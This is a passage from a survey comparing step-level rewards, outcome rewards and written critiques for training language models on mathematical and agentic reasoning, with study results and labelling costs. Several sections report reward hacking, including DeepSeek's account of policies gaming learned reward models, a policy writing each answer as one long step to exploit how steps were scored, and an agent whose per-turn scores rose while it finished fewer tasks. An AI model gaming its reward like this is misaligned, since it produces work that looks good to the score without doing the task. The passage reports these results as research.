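| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
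| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics competitions) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The PRM's overall lead of 9.1 points over the ORM comes mainly from the AP exams, which American students take for university credit. The ORM did worse than a majority vote on these exams. On the AMC competitions, which most resemble its training problems, the ORM was only 4.1 points behind the PRM. Step labels seem to have helped most on unfamiliar kinds of questions, though each exam has few questions.

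### Reconciling the two studies

Uesato and colleagues found little difference in final-answer accuracy between step supervision and outcome supervision. Lightman and colleagues found a large difference, using a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels, which covered about 75,000 solutions instead of 1,560. They think the number of labels explains most of the disagreement. In their controlled experiment, a little step supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, which is roughly the comparison that Uesato and colleagues made. With equal numbers of solutions, step supervision produced better results.

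Model size is a less likely explanation, because the small reward models also benefited from step labels. Problem difficulty may also matter, but neither study varied it while holding the amount of data fixed.

Lightman and colleagues judged solutions only by their final answers, so their results don't show whether the PRM chose solutions with sounder steps. Uesato and colleagues measured how sound the steps were, but found only a small difference between the PRM and the ORM.

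### A theoretical case for outcome rewards

Even if step labels contain more information, a learner might be able to recover what it needs from outcomes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that this is possible under certain conditions. They consider a fixed set of n solutions, each with H steps and a single total reward R. The learner looks for a step reward function r whose values add up to the observed totals:

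r̂ = argmin over r of Σ ( Σₕ r(sₕ, aₕ) − R )²,

where sₕ is the state before step h, aₕ is the step taken, and the outer sum runs over the solutions. The learner then uses r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards and continues as if it had real ones.

It isn't obvious that this should work, because errors can cancel. If r̂ is 0.3 too high for one step and 0.3 too low for the next, the total is still right. But if other solutions pass through the same state between those steps and continue differently, their totals will be wrong and expose the mistake. The proof uses this idea to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

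|J(π; r̂) − J(π; r*)| ≲ H^(3/2) √( C log(N/δ) / n ).

Here J is the average total reward of a policy π under the estimated rewards r̂ or the true rewards r*, N is the number of candidate reward functions, and ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The coefficient C measures how well the data covers the policy's behavior, and is the largest ratio of how often the policy reaches a given state and step to how often the data contains them.

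The bound shrinks as the data grows and depends only polynomially on H. With C and N fixed, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many solutions for the same guarantee. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap between process and outcome supervision probably comes from the algorithms used rather than a lack of information in the outcomes.

The theorem assumes that the total is the sum of the step rewards, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that C is not too large. The last assumption is a problem for language models, whose state is normally all the text so far. Two solutions that differ in their first line therefore never reach the same state, and C becomes the ratio of a whole solution's probability under the policy to its probability under the data. If the policy is twice as likely as the data to choose each of ten steps, that ratio is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.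 Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their analysis of a related method, and note that their bounds help more in settings such as robotics, where different paths can lead to the same state.

The theorem is also limited to the total reward, so it does not protect against solutions like the one about face masks when the reward is 1 for a correct final answer. A function that puts the whole reward on the last step would satisfy the theorem without locating any errors.

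Outcome rewards can be much worse than step rewards when the learner explores instead of using fixed data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct a two-step problem whose reward depends on d features. Existing algorithms can solve it with a number of attempts roughly proportional to d² if they see a reward for each step, but any algorithm that sees only the total needs a number that grows exponentially in d. This exponential gap is a worst case, since the paper also gives an efficient outcome-based algorithm for problems that meet coverage and other conditions.

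### DeepSeek's experience

The practical case for outcome rewards became much stronger in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning. The rewards came from simple rules that checked the model's final answers and their format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its own work and try other approaches, although the rules did not reward these steps.

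DeepSeek had tried PRMs early in the project and gave three reasons for abandoning them:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Labels from models may be unreliable, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM leads to reward hacking, where the policy finds ways to score well without doing the task well. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more computing power and complicates the process.

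The company found PRMs useful for choosing among samples and guiding a search, but judged their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. It cautioned that its failed attempts don't show that PRMs can't work, and it published no scores from those attempts.

The objection about hacking applies to learned reward models in general, not just those trained on step labels. DeepSeek avoided all learned reward models for reasoning tasks, including ORMs. When it later used learned rewards to make R1 more helpful, it limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to hacking. R1-Zero is therefore strong evidence for checking final answers by rule where that is possible, but weaker evidence against feedback on steps.

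### Better results with step rewards

Several researchers have since found ways to make step rewards work in reinforcement learning. Cheng, Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model on mathematics with a method called PURE. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also worked on mathematics in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*. Zhao and colleagues trained an agent to edit film trailers. The table shows average accuracy for mathematics and a score from 0 to 1 for the longest editing task.

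| Study | Outcome reward only | Simpler use of step rewards | Best use of step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 48.3% | 49.3% (no outcome reward) | 53.3% (with outcome reward) |
| Gan and colleagues | 63.0% | 59.0% (ordinary PRM) | 65.4% (PRM that allows for corrections) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.201 | 0.239 (fixed weight) | 0.293 (weight reduced to zero) |

In all three studies, the best results came from combining step rewards with outcome rewards.

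### Preventing reward hacking

*Stop Summation* (2025), the paper on PURE, proposes that reinforcement learning use the minimum of the step scores instead of their sum. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* defines the process reward as a sum over steps, which a policy can increase by adding easy steps. For example, if a solution has two steps that score 0.9 and 0.1, adding five harmless steps at 0.9 would raise the sum from 1.0 to 5.5 without fixing the mistake, while the minimum would stay at 0.1.

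The minimum alone did not prevent hacking, but training was stable for 500 steps when about a tenth of the problems also had an outcome reward. *Logs of PURE*, the researchers' experiment notes, reports how accuracy varied with that fraction. With 8,000 training problems, average accuracy was 48.3% when 80 had known answers, 53.3% when 800 did, and 50.9% when all did. The notes also report that training with ordinary discounted sums became stable when all 8,000 problems had known answers, reaching 51.2%, so the minimum matters most when outcome rewards are scarce.

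In one version of the training, the method for comparing step rewards happened to favour answers with fewer steps. Instead of padding its answers with extra steps, the policy learned to write each answer as one very long step. This supports DeepSeek's first objection as well as its third, because a policy that controls where steps begin and end can exploit the definition of a step.

For agents that use tools, a more natural unit is the turn, in which the agent takes an action and sees the result. In the video-editing experiments, a language model scored each turn. Early in training, these scores improved the agent's use of tools and encouraged it to look at the footage. With a fixed weight of λ = 0.5, the scores then kept rising while the agent completed fewer tasks, reasoned at excessive length and repeated tool calls.

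Zhao and colleagues prevented this by keeping λ at 0.5 for 20 updates and reducing it to zero over the next ten. The agent kept its early gains and then trained on outcomes alone. The relative improvement over outcome rewards was largest, at 45%, on a task that typically took more than 60 turns, and was at most about 10% on three shorter tasks. This fits the idea that step rewards matter more when a single outcome reward covers many actions, although the longest task had only 26 test examples.

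Another option is to keep retraining the PRM as the policy changes. The survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a method called PRIME that does this without step labels, which addresses DeepSeek's concerns about both labelling and reward hacking.

### Allowing for mistakes that the model corrects

Labels that stop at the first error fit older models better than current ones. A reasoning model may write "4 + 6 = 10. No, each pack holds 6 pens, so 4 × 6 = 24" and then finish the solution correctly. Annotators who stopped at "4 + 6 = 10" would leave the correction unlabelled, and a score that multiplies step probabilities could never rise above the low probability given to the mistaken step.

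Gan and colleagues train a PRM to predict two probabilities for each step: α, that it breaks reasoning that was valid until then, and β, that it repairs an earlier error. If gₜ is the probability that the reasoning is valid after step t, then

gₜ = gₜ₋₁(1 − αₜ) + (1 − gₜ₋₁)βₜ.

The reasoning counts as valid at the start, so g₀ = 1. If the mistaken addition has α = 0.9, g falls to 0.10. If the correction has α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, g rises to 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.8, or about 0.82.

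Since each value depends on the one before, a label on the final outcome also trains the predictions for earlier steps. The PRM can therefore learn from a small set of step labels and a larger set of outcome labels. Reinforcement learning with both kinds of label reached 65.4%, against 59.8% with only step labels and 61.6% with only outcome labels. Without the possibility of repair, the version using both reached 63.2%.

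Training used the PRM's scores only when all the policy's attempts at a problem failed, which is when GRPO has no training signal. An ordinary PRM used in the same way left the policy at 59.0%, below the 59.2% it had before training. Even in this limited role, a poor PRM can evidently keep training from improving the policy.

The average improvement over GRPO also comes from one test, AIME, where accuracy was 38.9% with the new PRM and 23.3% with GRPO. Across the other five tests, the new method averaged 70.7% and GRPO 70.9%. Step rewards may help mainly on the hardest problems, where all attempts often fail, but the evidence for that comes from only one competition.

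### Higher accuracy with worse reasoning

A step reward can improve the answers without improving the reasoning. In a small experiment by Palandye and colleagues, the step reward led to more correct answers than the outcome reward. But in a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% with the outcome reward and 56% before training. These figures contradict the abstract's claim that step rewards improved the validity of the reasoning.

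The reward for matching the reference calculations penalized length only if a solution was more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The model learned to write long solutions full of correct calculations, some of them repeated or contradictory. A mixed reward, with 90% of the weight on steps and 10% on the final answer, raised the share of well-formed solutions to 60% and lowered accuracy only slightly, to 61.1%. With 90% of the weight on the final answer instead, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than with either reward alone.

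## What each kind of feedback costs to collect

A program can compare a final answer with an answer key at almost no cost. Step labels and prose critiques require someone to read the solution and work out what is wrong with it. That takes minutes for a short answer and hours for a difficult proof, so researchers have tried to use models for much of the work.

### What researchers have paid

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had the same crowd workers give two kinds of feedback on machine-written answers to factual questions. In one task, workers marked each irrelevant, repetitive or false stretch of text, noted missing information and corrected the answer. This resembles an error report, except that the marks fall on phrases and sentences instead of reasoning steps. In the other, they compared answers and chose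 the better one. Each task took about 6 minutes per question and paid about $1.65. Writing a full answer to such a question takes about 15 minutes.

Having workers compare four answers to a question, in six pairs, cost the same as having them mark errors in just one. Detailed feedback therefore cost four times as much per answer.

Expert labelling is far more expensive. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), annotators labelled every step of 200 solutions that leading models had written to recent olympiad-level problems. Most had advanced degrees in mathematics. The work took over 500 hours, or about 2.5 hours per solution and 16 minutes per step.

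| Study | Feedback | Reported figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Critiques of short programs | $23 and 27 minutes per program | The critique and a human repair |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Critiques of summaries | About $40,000 in total | Critiques, comparisons, ideal summaries and all human evaluations |
| Wu and colleagues | Typed errors in short answers | $1.65 and about 6 minutes per answer | Marking errors and correcting the answer |
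| Uesato and colleagues | Step labels, grade-school problems | 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions | Only the labels kept, after discarding about 20% of the data |
| Lightman and colleagues | Step labels, competition problems | 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions | All labels, including quality control and unfinished tasks |
| Pandit and colleagues | Step labels, olympiad problems | Over 500 hours for 1,860 steps | The first annotation and three rounds of review |

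None of these figures is the price of a critique alone. Chen and colleagues paid for a critique and a repair together, at about three times Wu and colleagues' hourly rate. Chen and colleagues expected the critique to be the easier part, because a repair can also involve restructuring code, reading documentation and testing. The time per program was 4 minutes at the 10th percentile and 43 at the 90th.

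Annotating the 172 programs in the code study cost about $4,000, or $23 each. This produced 78 programs for training the final model, at about $51 per training example. Repeating the procedure would cost less, because 128 of the 172 needed only a critique.

The $40,000 for the summarization study comes to $8 for each of the 5,000 training posts. That is a generous upper limit on the cost of one critique, because the $40,000 also paid for the evaluations and for the same worker to compare two summaries and write an ideal one.

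### How much information a label carries

A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most 1 bit. The position of the first error among T steps, if there is one, carries at most log₂(T + 1) bits. PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, has about 10.7 labels per solution. If we take that as the number of steps, the limit is about 3.5 bits.

Those maximums hold only when every case is equally likely. In PRM800K, just 14.2% of the solutions ended correctly, because the researchers deliberately selected convincing wrong ones, so a verdict carries about 0.59 bits. Locating the error in each of the other 85.8% adds at most log₂(10.7), or 3.4 bits. That averages up to 2.9 bits per solution across the whole dataset, so most of the information is in the location.

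Whether step labels are good value for money depends on whether the problem has an answer key. Without one, as with a proof, annotators have to look for the first mistake anyway, so recording its position adds little cost. With one, as with an arithmetic problem, the final answer can be checked for free, so the annotator's entire wage pays for locating the mistake.

The count also doesn't measure how useful the information is. A reward model will probably learn less from a hundred labels on the same kind of mistake than from a hundred labels on different kinds, even when both sets carry the same number of bits.

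This kind of count is hard to apply to a critique because there is no fixed list of possible critiques. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token critique can be any of 50,000²⁰ strings, which corresponds to 312 bits, but nearly all of those strings are nonsense and many of the rest are paraphrases, such as "You should multiply" and "Use multiplication here". The important quantity is how much the critique changes the answers of the model that reads it, and that depends on the model.

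### Finding people who can do the work

Most people who apply to label reasoning steps aren't accurate enough, even on easy problems. Uesato and colleagues tested 91 candidates on solutions to grade-school problems and accepted 21. To pass, a candidate had to find the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions. The test only used solutions where three of the researchers had agreed on where that mistake was. Wu and colleagues chose 15 workers after reviewing about 70 submissions. For PRM800K, labellers first completed 30 test questions and had to agree with the researchers on at least 75%.

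Labellers still need to be checked after screening. Lightman and colleagues mixed 10 to 20 test problems into each round of labelling. They dismissed labellers whose accuracy fell too far, and used common mistakes to improve the training materials. Uesato and colleagues had two people label 20% of the training problems, then discarded all the work of four of the 21 annotators because they disagreed with others too often. That step alone removed 21% of the data.

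Critiques have to be checked in other ways. Chen and colleagues kept a critique only if the annotator's repair passed the unit tests and the researchers had checked by hand that the critique was correct. The $23 doesn't include the researchers' time.

An annotation task is harder to specify when annotators have to write text as well as give marks. Uesato and colleagues at first asked annotators to write a corrected version of each wrong step. Some annotators wrote the result of a calculation before the calculation itself, which is hard for a model that generates text from left to right. Others followed the reference solution even when the model had taken a different, valid approach. The researchers also had no easy way to measure whether two corrections agreed.

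The design of the task affects how much labellers have to read. In the first phase of PRM800K, they judged several alternatives for each step. When all were wrong, they could write their own, and the solution then continued from a correct step. Many of the alternatives were repetitive, and labellers spent a lot of time on long, uninteresting solutions. This phase produced only about 5% of the final data. In the second phase, labellers saw complete solutions and stopped at the first error.

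### Agreement between annotators

Annotators usually agree on where a solution first goes wrong. Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed 92% of the time, although this figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had used the same problems to remove unreliable annotators.

Agreement was much weaker for solutions with a correct final answer. Here two annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether all the reasoning was sound, but most of this agreement could be due to chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

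κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported κ was 0.34, so pₑ was about 0.80. Most of these solutions are sound, and two people who marked nearly everything as sound without reading it would usually agree. For the first error in the training problems, κ was 0.915.

An answer key can't identify solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Human step labels are least reliable for these solutions and need the most repetition. To measure trace error in ten models, Uesato and colleagues had two people check 200 solutions from each model, for a total of 4,000 readings. That is well over twice the number of solutions in the training data for their PRM.

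In the question-answering study, two workers agreed on whether the text was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent in 83% of sub-sentences, and on whether it contained factual errors in 92% of sentences. They rarely marked exactly the same words, so Wu and colleagues trained their reward models on whole sub-sentences and sentences. Wu and colleagues found that workers agreed more on each type of error than on which answer was better overall, because the error types were defined more concretely. In the summarization study, two annotators chose the same summary 70% of the time.

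Critiques have no equally simple measure. One critic may object that a summary omits the ending and another that it gets a name wrong, and both can be right. Scheurer and colleagues asked for only the most important shortcoming, which narrows the choice but still leaves it to the critic's judgment.

### Reusing feedback on a new model

Each critique addresses one answer, and a newer model may never make the mistake it describes. Chen and colleagues note that ILF needs new critiques for each new combination of model and task, though training on one dataset might also help with similar tasks.

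Step labels also apply to particular solutions, but developers usually train a reward model on them, which can then score any number of new solutions. The labels can also stay useful after the model that wrote the solutions has been replaced. PRM800K dates from 2023, and researchers were still using it to test automatic labels in 2026.

But reuse has limits. A 72-billion-parameter PRM based on Qwen scored 78.3 for finding the first error on ProcessBench, but 37.3 on the harder solutions that Pandit and colleagues collected. Developers can also use critiques to train a reusable judge, such as Ye and Benton's proxy reward model. Whether feedback stays useful after a model is replaced depends mostly on what developers train with it, and less on whether it is a label or prose.

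### Monte Carlo step labels

Human labels are unnecessary if a program can estimate whether each step is good. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the correct answer. A model called the completer continues the solution N times from that step. If its final answers are a₁, …, a_N and the correct answer is a*, there are two ways to compute the label:

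Soft label = (number of answers equal to a*) / N

Hard label = 1 if any answer equals a*, and 0 otherwise.

With made-up results, eight continuations from each possible first line of the pens problem might look like this:

| First step | Continuations that reach 19 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 = 24 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 |

In the second row, the model identified the mistake and started again in one continuation, which was enough to give the wrong step a hard label of "good".

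Wang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions, over four times as many as PRM800K contains. They trained a PRM on the hard labels, mainly because hard labels fitted an ordinary language-model training setup. Reinforcement learning with the PRM's scores raised the accuracy of the open model Mistral-7B on the MATH competition problems from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% using an ORM.

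The method replaces wages with computing costs, which can be large. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a visual-reasoning dataset with 3.17 million labelled steps and 16 continuations for each step, or about 51 million continuations in total.

Searching for the first error takes fewer continuations than testing every step. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes *OmegaPRM*, a method that uses binary search. It tests the middle of a solution, then moves to the later half if the reasoning can still succeed from there and to the earlier half if it can't. A ten-step solution has 11 possible outcomes, since the first error can be at any step or there can be no error, so four tests are enough. At eight continuations per test, that makes 32 continuations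 instead of 80. The search is reliable only if a solution that has gone wrong stays wrong, which is less often true of models that correct themselves.

### Noise in the automatic labels

Monte Carlo labels measure a model's chance of success after a step, not whether the step is correct. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) identify two resulting errors. A wrong step gets a good label if the model later corrects it, and a correct step gets a bad label if the model fails for some other reason.

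Hard Monte Carlo labels matched the human labels in PRM800K only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on the completer. Larger completers were no better. One with 32 billion parameters reached 63%, while a mathematics model with 1.5 billion reached nearly 66%. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes of its own, but it also reaches the right answer more often after a bad step, which causes that step to be labelled correct.

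If correct and incorrect steps are equally common, a step label that is right 65% of the time for both provides only about 0.07 bits of information, compared with 1 bit from a perfect label. Training on many examples can average out some of the random errors, but not the systematic ones. If the model that completes the solutions always reaches the right answer despite a certain kind of mistake, steps with that mistake will always be labeled correct.

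Label quality can matter more than quantity. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared process reward models on ProcessBench and found that the best one was trained on human labels for 264,000 examples. The second best was trained on 860,000 examples labeled by a language model acting as a judge. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels came last, despite having the largest dataset.

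Xie and colleagues combine the two automatic methods. A judge model with 7 billion parameters checks each successful continuation and no longer counts it as a success if it finds that a later step explicitly corrected the step being labeled. With this check or a larger judge, 67% to 71% of the labels were right.

They then train a PRM in several rounds. If the PRM's score for a step differs from the label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label in the next round. The average score on ProcessBench was 30.4 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels, 44.3 with the judge's corrections, and 57.4 when the PRM's scores also replaced labels. GPT-4o scored 61.9 without any training for the task. Replacing labels this way helped here, but a model that corrects its own training labels can also reinforce its own errors.

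### Cheaper methods from 2026

Lee, Hong and Lee (2026), in *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, avoid generating continuations for most or all steps. They measure how much a step raises the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer, compared with several wrong answers. For step s and question q, the score is

r(s) = log [p(A | q, s) / p(A | q)] − average over wrong answers B of log [p(B | q, s) / p(B | q)],

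where A is the correct answer. Take the pens problem with one wrong answer, 5, and made-up probabilities:

| | Probability of 19 | Probability of 5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any step | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| After 4 × 6 = 24 | 0.80 | 0.02 | +3.00 |
| After 4 + 6 = 10 | 0.05 | 0.60 | −3.18 |

The model only has to read the answers, which is much faster than writing new solutions. Labelling took 84% less time than the Monte Carlo method and generated 98% fewer tokens, and the resulting process reward model judged steps at least as well on two measures. Scores for the first steps were noisy because the model was still far from an answer. A version that also used Monte Carlo labels for those steps took 70% less time than the Monte Carlo method alone. Both versions need the correct answer to each problem.

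Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, need neither step labels nor answers. They insert a plus or minus sign after each step and compute how probable a language model finds those signs. The score for a first error at step j is

S(j) = log p(minus after step j) + Σ log p(plus after step t),

where the sum covers the steps before j. If the model gives a plus sign a probability of 0.2 after "4 + 6 = 10" and 0.7 after "10 - 5 = 5", the scores are −0.22 for an error in step 1, −2.81 for step 2 and −1.97 for no error. The method therefore favours step 1.

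Gadetsky and colleagues put several solutions in the same prompt, because models tend to judge cases more reliably together than separately. They then train a PRM to favour high-scoring positions. This PRM found first errors up to 15 percentage points more accurately than the same language model judging solutions one at a time. The training set was PRM800K with its human labels removed. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on labels, so training without them took about ten extra processor-hours.

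A PRM of this kind can only draw on information already in the language model. If the model rates a false lemma as plausible, no outside evidence corrects the error. In reinforcement learning, policies still exploited this PRM, though less often than one trained on true labels.

Developers can also save money by training on less data. Li and colleagues trained on a selected 10% of the visual-reasoning dataset and matched the results of using all of it. They preferred solutions that mixed good and bad steps and whose good steps had led to the right answer in most continuations. Steps with only one or two successes in 16 continuations did more harm than good, because they acted like wrong steps labelled as good. This selection saves money on training but not on labelling, because it needs Monte Carlo results for the whole dataset.

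### Critiques written by models

People first automated prose critiques by asking general-purpose models to criticise text. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer harmful requests, criticise each answer according to a written principle, and revise it. They then fine-tuned a model on the revisions, much as ILF does using human critiques. In this part of the training, people wrote the principles but not the critiques. The model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated. Large models did about as well when asked directly for a revision, though small ones did better with critiques.

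In the code study a year later, InstructGPT's critiques were also much worse than human ones. OpenAI then trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, specifically to criticise code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one. They also compared critiques, and OpenAI used these comparisons to train a reward model for CriticGPT.

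Reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with naturally occurring errors. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with CriticGPT reported fewer of these than the model did alone. People still had to plant bugs and rank critiques instead of writing every critique, and the trained critic could then review any amount of code.

By 2026, researchers studying critiques as training data often used a strong general model as the critic, as Song et al. and Maniparambil et al. did. This saves human time. In Ye and Benton's experiments, direct training used up to roughly 100,000 model judgments, which would have taken people about 10,000 hours at 6 minutes each. A careful critique of a 1,000-word story probably takes longer than that.

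Model critics are less dependable on difficult work. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models on their expert-labelled solutions, scoring each by the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so that guessing scores 50%. GPT-5, the best, scored 86.5%, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.3%. The weaker models failed mainly by accepting almost every step. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures probably understate what a critic can do now, but they show why a cheap critic may not be worth the saving.

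### Where people are still needed

Most of the automatic methods depend on earlier human work. Monte Carlo labels and the method of Lee and colleagues need answer keys, automatic checks on revised programs need unit tests, and Constitutional AI needs someone to choose the principles. People don't have to repeat this work for each new solution, which is the main reason the methods are cheap.

People also label the test sets. Gadetsky and colleagues trained their PRM without human labels but tested it on ProcessBench, which is labelled by humans. Xie and colleagues needed the human labels in PRM800K to show that a third of Monte Carlo labels were wrong. A test set can be much smaller than a training set, but its labels have to be more accurate, which is why Pandit and colleagues put theirs through three rounds of review.

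Expert labour is hardest to replace for open-ended problems, which make up 78.5% of the examples in *Hard2Verify*. A proof usually has no final answer to match, so Monte Carlo labelling doesn't apply. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but a proof in ordinary prose needs a reader who can tell whether each cited result supports the next step.

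## Whether the words or the location do the work

A critique can name the faulty step as well as explain the mistake, so directly comparing critiques with step labels can't show whether the words or the location helped. Experiments that change only one of the two are more informative.

### Location without words

Wu and colleagues tested location alone by training GPT-2 to avoid toxic language. An existing classifier scored text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic). One version of the model got a single reward at the end of its output, 1 − P(y), where P(y) is the classifier's score for the whole text. Another got a reward after each sentence j:

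P(y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) − P(y₁, …, yⱼ).

Suppose the toxicity score is 0 at the start and 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7 after each of three sentences. The sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.6 and 0, so the second sentence gets most of the penalty. They add up to −0.7, while the single reward for the whole output is 0.3. The intermediate scores always cancel out, so the two totals differ by the same constant for every output. Both methods therefore rank outputs the same way, but only the sentence rewards show which sentences raised the toxicity.

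| Training of GPT-2 | Toxicity | Perplexity (lower is more fluent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per output | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the highest score among four outputs for each prompt, averaged over prompts and three training runs. Sentence rewards reduced toxicity much more than a single reward for the whole output and harmed fluency less, even though outputs were at most 48 tokens long. This is good evidence that tying feedback to specific parts of the text helps, at least when a classifier can score unfinished text.

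The same researchers' experiment on answering factual questions is harder to interpret. They trained a separate reward model for each of three error types:

| Error type | Unit that gets a reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Part of a sentence | 0.3 |
| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | 0.5 |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 0.3 |

Each reward goes to the last token of its unit, so the reward for token t is

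rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1(t = Tₖⱼ) wₖ Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log [π(yₜ) / π₀(yₜ)],

where Tₖⱼ is the last token of unit j for error type k, wₖ is the weight and Rₖ is the reward model's score. The last term discourages the policy π from moving too far from its starting point π₀.

Wu and colleagues compared this with a single reward model trained on the same workers' overall preferences. On 200 test questions, evaluators preferred the answers from detailed feedback 61 times and those from overall preferences 49 times, with 90 ties. That gap could easily be due to chance, but the model trained on detailed feedback made fewer factual errors and left out less information.

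The advantage of structured feedback may not come from location. The overall reward model matched the workers' choices on only 57.2% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. The reward model for missing information also scored whole answers, but it matched on 70.9%. Asking about one kind of error evidently makes judging easier, whether or not anyone marks where the error is.

### Explanations in a verifier's training

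The reverse test is to add words to step labels. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2025) did this for verifiers, which are reward models that check solutions, in *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics*. They had GPT-4 explain the label on each step of a set of solutions. They then trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write these explanations, using 30,000 examples, before training it on ordinary labels. The finished verifier outputs only scores, so it takes no more compute to run than one trained without explanations.

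The table shows how often the verifier's choice from 256 solutions was correct.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| ORM | 86.2% | 35.9% |
| ORM, trained on explanations first | 87.3% | 37.4% |
| PRM | 87.1% | 36.7% |
| PRM, trained on explanations first | 87.6% | 37.8% |

The PRM rows come closer to isolating the effect of the words, because an ordinary PRM already learns from step labels. For the ORM, the explanations supply both the location of errors and the reasons for them, which may be why it gained more. The PRM's gains are small, about six problems on each test, and may not come entirely from the words, because some of the explained solutions came from PRM800K, whose human labels the ordinary PRM didn't see.

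Explanations helped only when they were accurate. Without the labels in its prompt, GPT-4 judged 59.7% of steps correctly on MATH problems. On a test of judging final answers, an ORM scored 85.9% without explanations, 86.2% with explanations that GPT-4 wrote without the labels, and 88.1% with explanations based on the labels. The verifier did worse with explanations from a weaker model, Mistral-7B, than with none.

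Gao and colleagues claim that explanations improve data efficiency by over 700%, based on the verifier overtaking the ordinary ORM after about 60,000 labelled examples. That count excludes the 30,000 explanations, which are the expensive part.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A verifier can also write its reasoning each time it checks a solution. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* calls such models generative PRMs and divides their work into two stages, "think" and "judge". An ordinary PRM, which outputs only numbers, is called discriminative.

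Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, built a generative PRM called ThinkPRM from very little data. They had a reasoning model write step-by-step checks of solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human labels on every step, about 8,000 labels in total. They then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on these checks and compared it with a discriminative PRM that started from the same model and trained on all 712,000 labels.

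ThinkPRM found first errors more accurately, by up to 8 points. It was also better at choosing solutions in subjects it hadn't trained on, by 8 points in physics and 4.5 in programming, though the physics test had only 86 questions. Each check took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, while a discriminative PRM processes the solution once and generates no text. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), describes the same trade-off for generative reward models in general, which take more computation to run but usually do better on unfamiliar tasks.

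The result shows that a few labels can be effective when the underlying model already reasons well. ThinkPRM also uses far more computation per solution, so the result doesn't show that explanations contain a hundred times as much information as labels. Its prose is reasoning that it generates itself rather than feedback from someone who knows more.

Step labels still mattered for choosing which prose to train on. When Khalifa and colleagues selected checks only by whether the final verdict was right, they had 128,000 examples instead of 65,000, but the resulting PRM was clearly worse.

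*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled comparison. A 32-billion-parameter model checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided the label for each step. The researchers used about 63,000 of these checks to train three judges from the same starting model. The first wrote only a final verdict, the second also gave a verdict on each step, and the third explained each step before judging it. Each judge then supplied the rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics.

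| What the judge writes | Score for finding first errors | Policy's accuracy, three tests | Policy's accuracy, six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict | Not applicable | 33.5% | Not reported |
| Step verdicts | 67.5 | 34.0% | 44.1% |
| Explanations and step verdicts | 65.7 | 41.1% | 47.4% |

Explanations made the judge slightly worse at finding errors but better as a source of rewards. The policy received none of the explanations, only a reward of 1 or 0 from the judge's final verdict, credited equally to every token.

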